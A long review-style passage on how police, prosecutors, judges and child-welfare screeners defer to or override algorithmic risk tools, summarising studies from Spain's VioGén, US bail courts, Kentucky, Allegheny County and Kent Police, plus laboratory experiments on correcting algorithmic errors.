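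The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) set a new protocol in January. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, police must enter more information about her, and some women receive personalised protection plans. The ministry's October statistics, *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), list four risk levels, from low to extreme, each with its own protection measures. Without the no-risk level, officers can't repeat the downgrade in the 2020 judgment.

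None of these changes shows outsiders how often officers now disagree with the software. Eticas, which studies the social effects of technology, writes in its *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022) that the ministry never took up its offer of an internal audit. Eticas then did an external one, using interviews and public information. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the results because Eticas had not used VioGén's own data. He also told the BBC that he was wary of an external audit because it might endanger the women in the system.

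### Bail judges who override often and badly

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6. Otherwise it recommended release, often with regular check-ins.

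The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, but only 12% of those to release, compared with 54% of those to detain. The two kinds of override were still almost equally common, because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases. In every 1,000 cases, judges detained about 100 people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released about 86 whom it recommended detaining.

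Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to find out whether the overrides helped. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) miss court or are arrested again. The researchers would rank all 100 by score, take the 80 with the lowest risk, and ask how many of those would have missed court or been arrested again. Using the same number keeps a lenient judge from looking unskilled just for releasing more people.

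The algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. The researchers got around it by comparing judges, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned cases almost at random within each shift. Suppose one judge releases 85% of the people with low enough scores, and 14% of those released miss court or are arrested. Another judge releases 95%, and 15% of those released miss court or are arrested. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 15.5% for the whole group. The judge in the example, at 20%, did worse than the algorithm would have.

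About 90% of the real judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides added 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which cases to override. For most judges, this supports Cutts's view that officials should follow a good tool consistently rather than correct it case by case.

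The other 10% did better than the algorithm, though they overrode its recommendations about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also had similar politics and years of experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the algorithm's data alone. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that they were adding something useful, while the others did worse than its imitation of them. The others gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings in the report, such as a threat to a victim. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case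 in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the others to demographic factors such as race.

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them individually. The comparison also works only because the law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. It would be much harder to apply to a prosecutor who must also consider the public interest.

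### Virginia, and the case against over-reliance

Sentencing judges also aim to punish and deter, so they can reject a risk tool's advice without disagreeing about the risk. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends alternatives to prison for some offenders. In a study that *Man and machine* summarises, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often ignored it and that its influence fell over time. If habit made judges more deferential, the tool's influence should have grown.

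The tool counted youth as a risk factor, and by departing from its recommendations, judges spared young defendants some of the longer sentences this would have led to. But they sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac's rough simulation suggests that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

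*Man and machine* concludes that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. It cites the decline in Virginia and frequent overrides in several places, including a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges departed from about 30% of recommendations. It also notes that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

The conclusion fairly describes how much judges defer overall, but it is weak evidence of whether they catch mistakes. Frequent overrides also don't mean that judges ignore the advice. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

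### Judges who never looked

Interviews can help explain why reviewers override an algorithm often or rarely. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's courts and related agencies, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool that the state began using in July 2020. The tool adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. After years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias, the state's sentencing commission decided not to show judges the score. If a defendant's risk is low or high, the judge's form reads "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing. Otherwise it reads "NA".

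Only two of the judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Most had settled habits about background reports. Some ordered one after every trial, while others almost never did, often because the reports contained little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or longer, and the defendant might spend that time in jail. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

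Pruss found that distrust of algorithms was rarely the main reason judges ignored the tool, although some did object in principle, including one who was "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Some of the tool's critics were enthusiastic about a more detailed risk assessment that their counties used. Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they probably knew more about such tools than most. The commission's figures support the finding, since judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

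These judges weren't correcting an algorithm. A judge's rate of agreement or override could look respectable even if the judge never read the recommendations. A judge who orders a report after every trial will agree with every recommendation to order one, and a judge who never orders reports will override them all.

Police officers also resist algorithms. Pruss describes Sarah Brayne's fieldwork with Los Angeles officers who used PredPol, a predictive policing system, and Angèle Christin's with prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial tool. Both groups feared that the technology would let managers monitor them and limit their discretion, so they dragged their feet or manipulated the data until it was useless. According to The Star, Spanish police were also sceptical of VioGén at first, but it became part of their daily work. So we can't conclude from Spain and the bail courts that police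 defer to algorithms and judges don't.

### Agreement without an algorithm

A 95% agreement rate looks less remarkable when compared with how often legal officials agree with one another. How often prosecutors accept police decisions depends heavily on the crime. In the city that Lin and colleagues studied, nearly half of felony arrests led to no charge. But prosecutors almost always file charges after arrests for minor crimes, according to Harvard Magazine's *Reassessing Punishments for Misdemeanors* (2025). In that article, the law professor Alexandra Natapoff argues that prosecutors are rubber-stamping arrests they should be screening, since courts later dismiss many of the charges.

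Baughman and colleagues' *Charging "Handoffs" Between Police and Prosecutors* (2026) compares what police recommended with what prosecutors filed in 414 case files from 2019, containing 1,340 charges, in one mid-sized American county. Police and prosecutors generally chose charges of similar severity, except in weapons cases. Prosecutors may have deferred to the police, or the police may have learned which charges prosecutors would accept. The comparison measures how serious the charges were, not how often prosecutors refused to file any.

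The best figures on how quickly reviewers decide come from search warrants. Before police in the United States search a home or a phone, a judge usually has to agree that there is probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. In Utah, officers apply through an electronic system that records when the judge opens each application and when they decide. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined 33,465 applications from 2017 to 2020 and found that judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Given the length and complexity of the documents, the researchers estimate that judges skimmed or didn't finish reading at least half of the warrants they approved.

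The researchers do not go so far as to call the process a rubber stamp. Some applications were revised several times, and approval rates could differ by 15 or 20 percentage points between judges in the same district. The standard of proof is low and the documents are usually short, so a quick approval can be correct. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its methods. But the researchers also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague and others with important errors that the judge had missed. This is better evidence of poor review than the three-minute review time or the 98% approval rate, because a careful reader could have caught these mistakes.

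Warrant reviews were already quick before electronic forms. Researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985 found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. *Man and machine* cites even older research on bail, in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost entirely. Because people deferred to recommendations long before software produced any, we can't tell whether VioGén made Spanish officers more deferential without knowing how often they accepted a colleague's assessment before 2007.

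### Why the rates differ

Neither 95% agreement nor a 30% override rate shows whether reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes. The clearest evidence is that the bail judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

American judges disagreed with the algorithm more often than Spanish police did, even though they spent less time with the person being assessed. Meeting the defendant at a hearing therefore does not seem to explain the difference. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant nothing. A VioGén assessment takes at least a couple of hours, and police interviewed González Escarraman for about five hours.

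More likely, the Spanish officers had already put their impressions into the answers. An officer who believes a woman's account of her partner's jealousy ticks the box, which raises the score. Bail judges, by contrast, receive a score that someone else has calculated, mostly from criminal records. The report they see may mention facts that the score leaves out, such as the defendant's homelessness or mental illness. In about 8% of cases, a pretrial officer also uses the report to recommend overriding the algorithm, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who follows that recommendation departs from the algorithm on a colleague's advice.

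Reviewers may also fear blame more for wrongly overriding the algorithm than for wrongly agreeing with it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found some support for this in a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that advice to release makes release less risky for the judge, who can point to it if the defendant commits a crime.

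Fear of blame could explain why a Spanish officer would hesitate to lower a score, especially after the 2020 judgment. It doesn't explain why so few officers raise one, since a higher score is safer for the officer if the woman is later attacked. Workload seems to explain that better. Fear of blame also doesn't explain the bail judges' decisions well, because they released more than half of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, and release is the decision most likely to end in a scandal. The law directed them to release most defendants, which may have mattered more to them than the score.

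Spain allows a comparison between different reviewers of the same tool, because judges see the risk level that the police have accepted. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger to women rated at medium or high risk. She must also find evidence of a crime, so refusing an order does not always mean that she disagrees with the score. Valdivia and colleagues describe a Basque judge who disregarded a low score from the region's own tool. The man had made no death threats, but he had been walking around his ex-wife's home and ringing her entryphone, and there had been earlier complaints and a restraining order against him. The judge treated the risk as high and proposed another order.

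## Field and natural experiments: what reviewers do when the algorithm is wrong or absent

Researchers can't tell from an override rate alone whether the algorithm is good or the reviewer is missing its mistakes. They can tell when the algorithm's output varies across comparable cases, because any difference in the decisions must then come from the output. Agencies would rarely give officials wrong scores on purpose, but software faults, risk-level cut-offs and changes in the law have sometimes had a similar effect by accident. A court in Wisconsin and a police force in England have used random selection.

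### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The closest study of screening itself is of a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff choose which calls to send for investigation. Their job resembles that of a police crime desk. They decide from a first report, the county can investigate only some of the calls, and no social worker visits the family if staff decide against investigating. Studies of bail and sentencing, by contrast, examine decisions made after an arrest.

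In August 2016 the county began showing staff a score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from the family's records. It reflected how likely the children were to end up living away from home or to be the subject of another call. If the score for living away from home reached 18, the software labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

The county later found that some scores were wrong, mainly because database queries had returned zero for families that did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made. They analysed 11,802 calls, leaving out those the law required staff to send for investigation.

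Staff investigated 66% of all the calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Their catch rate, the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that reviewers change, was therefore 43%. That is less impressive when compared with their false override rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers change. Staff closed the other 34% of all labelled calls, so they closed slightly less than 34% of the correctly labelled ones. If one label in five was wrong, for example, the false override rate would be about 32%, and staff would have been only 11 percentage points more likely to override a wrong label than a correct one.

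Staff corrected errors better when the displayed score was too low than when it was too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed score for living away from home was more than 12 points too low, calls that should have carried the mandatory label were as likely to be investigated as calls that did carry it. When the score was too high, staff made a clear correction only in the top band.

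This is encouraging for police screening, where the more harmful error is closing a case that should have gone forward. The hotline staff could catch those calls because they received every call along with its score. If the county had used the score as a filter, staff would never have seen the lowest-scoring calls, about 30% of which they sent for investigation.

Later outcomes suggest that the staff were usually right to worry. When they sent on a call with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, social workers opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other calls in that band. Nobody knows what social workers would have found in the calls that staff closed.

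Staff who never looked at the score could have produced a similar pattern by reading the records. But the actual staff do seem to have used the score to some extent. Before the software arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have earned a mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, so the score changed which families they chose rather than how many.

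Several features of the hotline made this kind of mistake easier to catch than most. The staff could open the county's data system and see the history missing from the score. They had also learned to judge calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people hired later might rely on it more. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only if the family has a record, so the affected families probably had longer histories than others with the same displayed score. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the model should have calculated, such as 18 instead of 17, but not if it was calculated correctly and was a poor guide to the family's risk.

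Criminal courts provide similar evidence. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied mistakes people made when calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges in cases of violent offences were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low and tended to discount one that was mistakenly high. The mistakes still affected sentences. Maryland's judges were therefore better at resisting errors that would have hurt the defendant, unlike Allegheny's staff, who were better at resisting those that would have left a child at risk.

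### Scores shown at random in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of how a modern risk score affects real decisions by judges, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the arrested person go free on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. Court staff calculated a score for every case from the person's age and criminal history, and a formula turned the score into a recommendation. The judge received a printout of the score and recommendation only if the case number was even.

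A clerk gave out the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not influence them, so the two groups of cases were alike apart from the printout. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. The published results cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year of a trial that lasted about 30 months.

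The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Most of the agreement therefore did not come from deference, because the judge and the algorithm would have reached the same answer separately. Without the comparison group, a court could easily have attributed all of the 75.5% to the algorithm's influence.

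In this trial, the judge departed from 24.5% of recommendations when given the printout, while decisions made without it differed from about 30% of recommendations. *Man and machine* counts the trial as evidence against over-reliance because the judge departed from about 30% of recommendations, but that figure comes from the cases in which the judge had not seen them.

The recommendation had more effect when it was harsh. In the same trial, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge set cash bail in 43% of the cases where the formula recommended it but the judge did not see the recommendation. Showing the recommendation raised that share to 52%. Where the formula recommended a signature bond, showing the recommendation raised agreement only from 85% to 89%. These changes almost cancelled out, and the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation.

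### Comparing errors when some outcomes are missing

To find out whether the printout improved decisions, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, because nobody learns what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Looking only at the people who received signature bonds would be misleading. A judge who grants these bonds only to the safest people will have few failures, but may also be jailing many people who would have caused no trouble. The people who received cash bail may differ from those who received signature bonds, because the judge chose them for reasons that may not appear in the data.

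Random assignment allows a comparison without guessing the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set out the method, and the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests show how it works:

| Decision and outcome | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
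| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail, so behaviour on a signature bond is unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is unknown, but it should be the same in both columns because case numbers decided who went into which group. The judge correctly gave signature bonds to 53.1% of people with the score and 52.4% without it. Whatever the unknown share is, the percentage of people given unnecessary cash bail must therefore have been 0.7 points lower with the score. Wrongly granted signature bonds also fell, by 1.1 points (second row). Together, that is about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases after rounding, a difference small enough that chance could easily have produced it.

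For missed court dates, the same calculation gives slightly more errors with the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in errors, using a more precise version of the method and slightly updated data. The method gives the difference between the two error rates but not the rates themselves, so the judge could be right in most cases or in barely half of them.

The trial had no group in which the formula alone decided, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case, so they could work out the best and worst results it might have had. Without the printout, the judge granted signature bonds to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court knows how they behaved. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the formula recommended signature bonds, and no one knows how they would have behaved on those bonds.

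Suppose police later arrested 10 of the 195 for a violent offence, which is close to the average rate in the trial. The formula would have avoided those 10 errors but set unnecessary cash bail for the other 185, making 175 more errors than the judge. In the best case for the formula, all 89 of the remaining people would have stayed out of trouble and it would have spared them unnecessary bail, but it would still have made 86 more errors than the judge.

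The real analysis also used details of each case to narrow the range. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have set significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge and made more errors overall when predicting violent offences. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that 90% of bail judges in another city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. The formula may have ranked people well but set the threshold for cash bail too low. The Dane County result also depends on counting an unnecessary bail decision and a new offence equally. If one violent offence counted as much as 20 unnecessary bail decisions,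 avoiding 10 offences would outweigh setting bail for 185 people who didn't need it. Imai and colleagues likewise found the recommendations too severe unless a new crime is given enough weight.

The trial provides little evidence that the judge simply followed the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the judge corrected its mistakes either. When Ben-Michael and colleagues grouped the cases by the algorithm's recommendation, they found no clear sign that the judge knew which recommendations to reject. Weak evidence suggested that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

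The judge saw the printout in half of the cases and could also have learned from them what it usually recommended, which would make the two groups more alike. The errors were failures to predict what people would do months later, and no document in the file could have settled that. A judge might do much better at noticing that the printout listed somebody else's convictions.

### Either side of a cut-off

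Many tools turn a detailed score into a few labels. People who score just below a cut-off are nearly the same as people just above it, but they receive different labels. Any jump in decisions at the cut-off therefore shows how much the label itself affects those decisions.

Between 2011 and 2013, bail officers in Kentucky courts scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points, but told the judge by telephone only whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). Albright examined how often judges released people without requiring money up front in about 131,000 cases from that period.

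The simplest test compares defendants just on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, because from June 2011 the state recommended release without money bail for both groups. Judges were still 9.9 percentage points more likely to grant it to those just on the low side, so for roughly one in ten defendants near the line, the decision depended on whether the officer said "low" or "moderate".

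The recommendation also changed at the line between moderate and high. Defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail 16% of the time, and the rate was 12.7 points higher just below the line. About 60% of those just above the line had an earlier felony conviction, compared with 40% just below, but that difference existed before the recommendations began, when the gap in release rates was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. This may be slightly too high, because Albright estimates that judges consulted the risk level in only about 80% of cases before the change made it compulsory.

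Recommendations affected judges' decisions even when they added no new information. Anyone could see that people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points when the state began recommending it.

However, Kentucky's judges still rejected more than half of the recommendations to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which they could do by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". They had released about 31% of these defendants without money bail before the change, and the recommendation raised that share by roughly 15 points. An observer who looked only at overrides would have concluded that the recommendations had little influence, although they had increased lenient decisions by about half.

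In 2018 the economist Bo Cowgill studied cut-offs in COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. As Albright notes, Cowgill also found that a change of label affected what happened in criminal proceedings. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) uses a date as the cut-off, comparing defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county adopted a risk score. Judges released more of the later group without money bond. Comparing dates shows the effect of the whole policy, including any instructions that came with the score.

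Judges' decisions can jump at a cut-off even when the judges are careful. A judge who hears only "high risk" cannot know that the person scored 14 rather than 24, and can reasonably treat them as a typical high-risk defendant. The fault then lies partly with a system that had the exact score but didn't show it to the judge. Cut-off studies also don't measure what judges do in cases far from the cut-off, where a wrong label might be easier to notice.

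### Release without a judge

Kentucky later removed the judge from some bail decisions. Between 2013 and 2017, its counties introduced a programme that automatically released people who scored below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12 and whose charges were all on a list of minor offences, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. An officer still collected the information and worked out the score. About 21% of cases qualified. A judge decided the rest as before, usually within a few minutes over the telephone.

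Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, compared people who qualified with people in the same county who didn't, before and after the programme began. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change among those who qualified was due to the programme. The results cover 99 of the state's 120 counties:

| Outcome for people who qualified | When judges decided | Effect of automatic release |
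|---|---|---|
| Release with no financial condition | 19.8% | +50.5 percentage points |
| Release within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 percentage points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | −20.7 hours |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 percentage points |
| New arrest before the case ended | 8.4% | +0.7 percentage points (not significant) |

The people who qualified spent a combined 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. The estimate for new arrests is less certain and is consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of 1.7 points.

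The judges' review had not been perfunctory. After a telephone call lasting a few minutes, they could tell which of these people were more likely to turn up, even though the score had classed them all as low risk. The judges had released about a fifth of them with no financial condition, and Albright estimates that the people released only because of the programme were about twice as likely to miss court as that fifth.

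They drew on real knowledge about the cases, but the decisions they based on it did little good. Of the people whom the programme spared a financial condition, only 6.5% missed court as a result. The condition would not have changed whether the other 93.5% attended.

The programme removed both the judge and the bail conditions the judge would have set, so the overall results do not isolate the effect of human review. Differences between counties help to separate the two effects. Where judges had mostly set unsecured bail, which people pay only if they break the rules, automatic release shortened time in jail with almost no increase in missed court dates or arrests, so the judge's involvement had mainly caused delay. Automatic release had larger effects where judges had required money up front. Almost half of the people spared this requirement got out within a day when they otherwise would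 not have, but more of them missed court and probably more were arrested again.

Kentucky still keeps some cases away from judges. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services, staff present a case to a judge if the person does not qualify for release before the first court appearance. The people whose cases this filter keeps from a judge are released, so Kentucky's results are a poor argument for automating the closure of crime reports.

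### Investigating cases that Kent would have closed

The Dane County researchers worked around the missing outcomes. Kent Police obtained them directly for its minor-assault tool, and McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, report the results. The force took a random selection of 788 cases and sent all of them for full investigation, whatever the tool advised:

| Tool's advice | Cases investigated | Cases solved | Share solved |
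|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 360 | 19 | 5.3% |
| Close | 428 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Total | 788 | 22 | 2.8% |

The force selected the cases at random and investigated them all, so the three solved cases in the second row are a fair guide to the solvable cases it normally loses by following the tool. Kent's earlier test could not show this, because a case counted as solvable only if police had already solved it.

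McFadzien and Sherman conclude that the tool had become more accurate since its original tests, though how much depends on the measure. Wrongly rejected cases fell from about 3% to 0.4% of all cases. But police solved 15% of cases in the earlier test and only 2.8% in the later one, so there were far fewer solvable cases to miss. Among cases that police could solve, the share the tool wrongly rejected fell only from 19% to 14%. The later figure is based on three missed cases out of 22, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%, and the tool may not have improved at all.

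The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how many solvable cases the tool holds back in everyday use. In the first half of 2018, it held back 4,520 cases from immediate investigation. If police could have solved 0.7% of them, that would be about 32 cases, although the true number could be below 10 or above 90. Police may have investigated some of these later, after a supervisor intervened or new evidence emerged.

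Finding the three cases took 428 investigations that the force would otherwise have avoided, or 143 for each case solved, compared with 19 among the cases that the tool recommended. If an investigation took four hours, for example, the extra work would come to 1,712 hours, or about 570 for each solved assault. Few forces would investigate every minor assault if solving one took that much work. But the extra investigations also provided the only direct estimate of how many solvable cases the tool was missing, and McFadzien and Sherman propose using such random checks continuously so that a force can close more cases safely.

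The result is stronger evidence about the algorithm than about the people who review its advice. It shows that a supervisor who checked these 428 closures could have kept open at most three cases that police would go on to solve, so a very low override rate would have been reasonable. The estimate also depends on investigators putting the same effort into both groups. A detective who knew that the tool had advised closing a case might give up on it sooner, which would make the tool look safer than it was.

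## Laboratory and survey experiments on deference to algorithms

In an experiment, researchers write the algorithm's advice themselves, so they know which advice is wrong and can count how often participants notice. They can also change one feature at a time, such as when the advice appears or how much work it takes to correct it. But most participants are members of the public who spend an hour or less at a computer, and their answers don't affect whether anyone is jailed or a case is investigated.

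### Members of the public judging defendants

In 2019, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction, learned that the program was right 68% of the time, and answered again. They changed their prediction in 7% of cases, according to *Man and machine*.

The 7% understates the program's influence, because participants had no reason to change a prediction that the program agreed with. If they and the program had initially agreed in 70% of cases, participants would have changed 7 of the other 30 predictions, or nearly a quarter of those the program contradicted. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the influence may still have been weaker than usual. Participants knew that the program was often wrong, and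 they had committed to an answer before seeing its prediction.

In the same year Green, who later wrote the critique of human-oversight rules, and Yiling Chen ran an experiment that gave only some participants an algorithm's risk estimates. Those participants predicted more accurately than the others but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants followed a high-risk prediction more readily when the defendant was Black, and a low-risk prediction more readily when the defendant was white. A reviewer who did this would add prejudice to the decisions, yet the override rate would make the review look independent.

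In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied which errors people correct. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background. They could take their estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the estimates, and a second group of 184 could adjust them.

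Being allowed to adjust estimates made people more willing to use the model. People without that option chose the model 66% of the time, and people with it did so 7 percentage points more often. However, they were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it less. They did the same with another person's estimates, so deference to machines cannot be the whole explanation.

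A more likely explanation is that participants had only the facts the model had used. If a teenager with an unpromising profile did very well on the test, the model's estimate would be too low, but it would look reasonable to a participant who saw only the same profile. In a blog post about the study, Sele and Chugunova accept that the outcome may depend on how expert the reviewers are and whether they can examine the algorithm's inputs. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could open a family's records, and they corrected many scores that were far too low.

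### Police officers and prosecutors

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, tested 124 Dutch police officers on a mock version of a system that the Dutch police were developing. The system predicts how offenders will flee, so that officers can seal off the area. Officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to go. The software recommended one of the two places at random. In each scenario, only one of the places fitted officers' intuition. In the robbery, for example, it was the one near the motorway, because officers expect such robbers to escape in fast cars.

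Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched their intuition and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it did not, and the researchers estimated the difference at 0.38 points. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were only slightly more likely to follow it. At the estimated rate, an extra 0.38 points of trust would raise the share of officers following a recommendation from, say, 70% to 72%.

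Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not trust AI blindly. They see more sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing view. The evidence for confirmation bias is reasonable, but the evidence against blind trust is weaker, because even the recommendations that went against officers' intuition scored above the middle of the scale. The researchers left the group that received no recommendation out of the analysis, so readers cannot tell how far the advice changed officers' choices. Neither location was the correct answer, so the experiment did not test whether officers notice mistakes.

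If officers screening cases behave the same way, they will catch the errors that surprise them and miss those they would have made themselves. A sergeant who expects bicycle thefts to go unsolved will probably accept the closure of one that should have stayed open. An algorithm trained on the force's past cases may well make the same prediction.

Ramos Maqueda (2025), in *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, registered a plan to test whether prosecutors follow a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending more closely when others can see it. The plan was to invite all 1,250 active public prosecutors in the Czech Republic, plus 80 trainees. Each would read two invented theft cases and recommend a sentence. One third would get no score. Another third would get a score and be told that nobody else could see it. The rest would get a score and be told that it was in the court file, where the judge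 could read it.

If prosecutors followed the shared score more closely than the private one, that would support the idea that officials follow algorithms partly to avoid blame. Ramos Maqueda planned to run the survey in January and February 2025, but the registry entry contains no results. The expected 200 to 250 replies, or about 75 prosecutors per group, would be enough to reliably detect only a large effect, such as a change of about 20 percentage points in how often prosecutors recommend prison. The plan includes no deliberately wrong scores, so the experiment would measure how the score influences prosecutors but not whether they catch errors.

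### When a correction takes work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct AI less often when doing so takes extra effort. The original study, *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), supports this, but its full results are more mixed.

The participants, American crowd workers who do small paid tasks online, checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. In fact, the researchers had prepared the figures and put in errors. Each participant checked ten figures, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half only had to mark the wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

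Having to type a correction made people catch fewer errors, but it also made them reject fewer correct figures. The two effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% among people who had to type corrections and 66% among the others. The difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

Agencies that require written reasons for overrides should expect a similar result, with fewer good overrides as well as fewer bad ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on which mistake does more harm. When a sergeant checks proposed closures, missing a wrong closure usually does more harm than overriding a correct one, so making it harder to disagree is a poor choice even if overall accuracy stays the same.

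In this experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

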